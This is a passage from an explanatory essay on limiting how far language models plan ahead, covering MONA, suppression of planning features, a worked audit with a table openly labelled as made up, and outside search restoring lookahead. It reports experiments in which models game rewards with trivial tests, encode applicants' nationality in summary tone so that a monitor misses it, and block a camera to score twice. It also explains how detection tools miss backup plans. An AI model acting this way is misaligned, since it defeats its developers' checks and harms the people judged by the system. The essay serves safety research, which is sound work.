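The gains didn't come from depth alone. An ordinary 32-layer network solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer network with 15 latent steps, which requires about as much computation, solved 89%. Training on the later cells evidently taught the network to use the extra steps well. But when Noci and colleagues added the method to two small pretrained language models, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training.

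This network can decode greedily and write no reasoning text, so a developer checking a limit on planning would find nothing unusual in its output settings.

### Limiting which outcomes training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its actions, and a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. The model can therefore learn strategies whose early steps make sense only because of later ones. Some of these strategies are reward hacks, which score well in a way the developer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the reward horizon to prevent hacks that take more than one step.

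Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, favours the action that maximises

r_i + approval_i

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. The model can therefore still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

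Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed these tests but did badly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

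In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the application with the more negative summary. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

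The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With a long enough reward horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and scored twice. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended.

These are small demonstrations, and both language tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also had to tell Gemini that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. Even so, limiting the reward horizon changed long-range behaviour in these experiments, which a narrower beam would not be expected to do.

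A model trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify losing such strategies. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A developer therefore has to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge.

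### Rewarded outcomes and anticipated outcomes

A reward horizon limits which outcomes shape what a model learns to do, but not which outcomes it can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack and still have no reason to prepare one. The language model behind the agent may have learned about loans, monitors and human behaviour before MONA training began.

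Conversely, the ordinary loan agent may never have represented the later decision while it wrote its summary. Gloomy wording for certain applicants led to higher rewards, so training could have reinforced that wording directly. This would be amortised planning, with a reward horizon of two steps and possibly no online lookahead. A search of the activations for a representation of the coming rejection might then find nothing, even though the summary still served to bring the rejection about.

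The two limits therefore need separate checks. A developer can verify a reward horizon by confirming in the training code that no later reward affects an earlier step, but has to test the model to find out what it can anticipate. A short reward horizon removes one incentive to pursue distant goals, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still attempt a multi-step hack because of a character it acquired in some other part of its training.

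### Removing planning features

If researchers can find the features that carry a plan, they can suppress them while the model runs. In the experiments described earlier, this changed both the planned word and the words leading up to it. Suppression can therefore block a known plan and show how that plan affected the output. Using it to limit how far ahead a model plans in general is much harder.

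One problem is that planning features have other uses. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features that lead a model to write "an" before "accountant" represent accountants whether or not the model is planning to mention one. Permanently removing them would also damage the model's ability to read and write about accountants. They also did not find one circuit that handles all planning, so removing the mechanism for choosing between "a" and "an" would leave the one for rhymes in place.

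Detection also misses some planning features. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features was fairly precise but missed many of them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* counts a feature as encoding a future token only if that token is among those the feature promotes most strongly. A feature that encodes a plan to end on a refusal might not meet this condition, because a refusal can be worded in many ways.

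Small gaps in detection matter if a plan has backups. Suppose a network stores a plan in three interchangeable features and a tool finds each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It finds all three only 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the plan survives almost half the time.

The network may also switch to a different plan or mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model planned a line ending in "habit" instead. The suppression removed one plan but left the ability to plan intact. If training continues after a mechanism is removed, the loss that produced it may produce another. The best evidence of success is therefore a change in what the model can do. If its early choices still suit a distant requirement after the removal, some form of foresight remains, even if the tool no longer finds any planning features.

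### An audit of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot plan past the next sentence because it decodes greedily and uses no reasoning tokens. An auditor first needs to turn this claim into a testable prediction, which is that a requirement that applies several sentences later should not affect the sentence the model is writing now.

The auditor writes 200 prompts like this one: "The ferry goes to Ness and the bus goes to Holm. Ness sells kites and Holm sells lamps. Write a five-sentence story. In the first sentence, Mara boards the ferry or the bus. In the last, she comes home with a kite." Only the ferry fits the ending. The bus is the right choice in half of the prompts, and the auditor shuffles the vehicles, towns and goods so that the model can't rely on a familiar link between ferries and kites.

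Decoding is greedy throughout, and only the distant requirement changes. A control prompt mentions the kite but leaves the ending open, to check whether the word alone makes the model favour the ferry. The results in this table are made up.

| Test | Reasoning tokens | First sentence has the vehicle that leads to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Ending requires the object | 0 | 78% |
| Prompt mentions the object, ending left open | 0 | 51% |
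| Ending requires the object, town representation swapped | 0 | 31% |
| Ending requires the object, random change of equal size | 0 | 76% |
| Ending requires the object | 50 | 90% |
| Ending requires the object | 500 | 98% |

On 200 prompts, guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 78% is about eight standard errors above that, and the control shows that mentioning the object isn't enough to produce that score. The model's first sentence therefore depends on a requirement four sentences away, so the claim is false whether or not the auditor can look inside the model.

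To help explain the result, the auditor replaces the activations that represent Ness just before the story begins with those that represent Holm, leaving the prompt unchanged. The model then usually picks the bus, while a random change of the same size has little effect. Swapping the town tests whether the model uses an intermediate step between the ending and the vehicle. Swapping the representation of "ferry" for that of "bus" would show little, because the model is about to write one of those words anyway.

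In this test, the prompt states the ending. To find out whether the model also chooses endings itself, the auditor could leave the ending open, note which one the model writes, and check whether features representing that ending are active before the first sentence. If suppressing those features changed both the ending and the details that prepare for it, the model would meet the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planning.

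In the sweep of token budgets, raising the budget from 0 to 500 reasoning tokens improves the score by 20 points, so the developer's cap removes some foresight. But the model already scores 28 points above chance without reasoning tokens, and the cap can't remove that advantage. The auditor should repeat the sweep with filler tokens and with longer prompts, since either may allow the model to do more computation in parallel.

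Finally, the auditor checks how much hidden computation the architecture allows when the model writes no reasoning tokens. A model trained by Noci and colleagues' method writes none but runs many hidden steps before its answer. The auditor therefore asks how many layers the model has, whether they loop, whether activations return to the first layer without becoming a token, and whether an operator can raise the number of hidden steps. If an operator can, results at the current setting are weak evidence of what the model could do at a higher one.

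If the first score had been 52%, the auditor still couldn't accept the claim as written, because the model might have been confused by the rules about towns or might plan only in other kinds of text. The auditor would try easier rules, worked examples in the prompt and different tasks, such as code in which an early choice of data structure has to suit a function much further down. If the model scored at chance on every test, the developer could report that it showed no foresight beyond one sentence on those tasks, with that architecture and token budget, but not that it cannot plan further ahead.

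### When outside search supplies the lookahead

A limit inside the network can also fail, because a program outside it can look ahead instead. On a graph with five arms, Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks pick the right one only 20% of the time, but given the first node of any arm, they can follow that arm to its end. A program could start one answer on each arm, let the network finish all five, and keep the one that reaches the goal. That would solve nearly every graph, even though the network has learned nothing about choosing an arm.

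An outside program can't recover a plan from a network trained this way if it relies on the network's ranking of the first steps, because that ranking is no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan write that no outside program can recover a plan, but a program that checks for itself whether a path ends at the goal doesn't need the ranking.

Search can make up for other internal limits in the same way. A shallow network can't carry out a long chain of hidden steps, but when it writes a continuation, the results go back into its first layer as tokens. If a developer has suppressed the features for a planned ending, a program can generate many endings and work back from the best one. Predictive-Decoding already adds this kind of foresight to ordinary language models.

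Training can also introduce lookahead from outside the agent. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a rollout. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The agent being trained still optimised only one step, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to the tone and the approval rewarded the agent for the result. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the grid-game result, also warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

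A restriction on planning therefore has to cover the whole system, including any program that runs the model repeatedly and scores the results. A company that serves a model itself can control its own search programs and watch for customers who build their own. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can add the search back.
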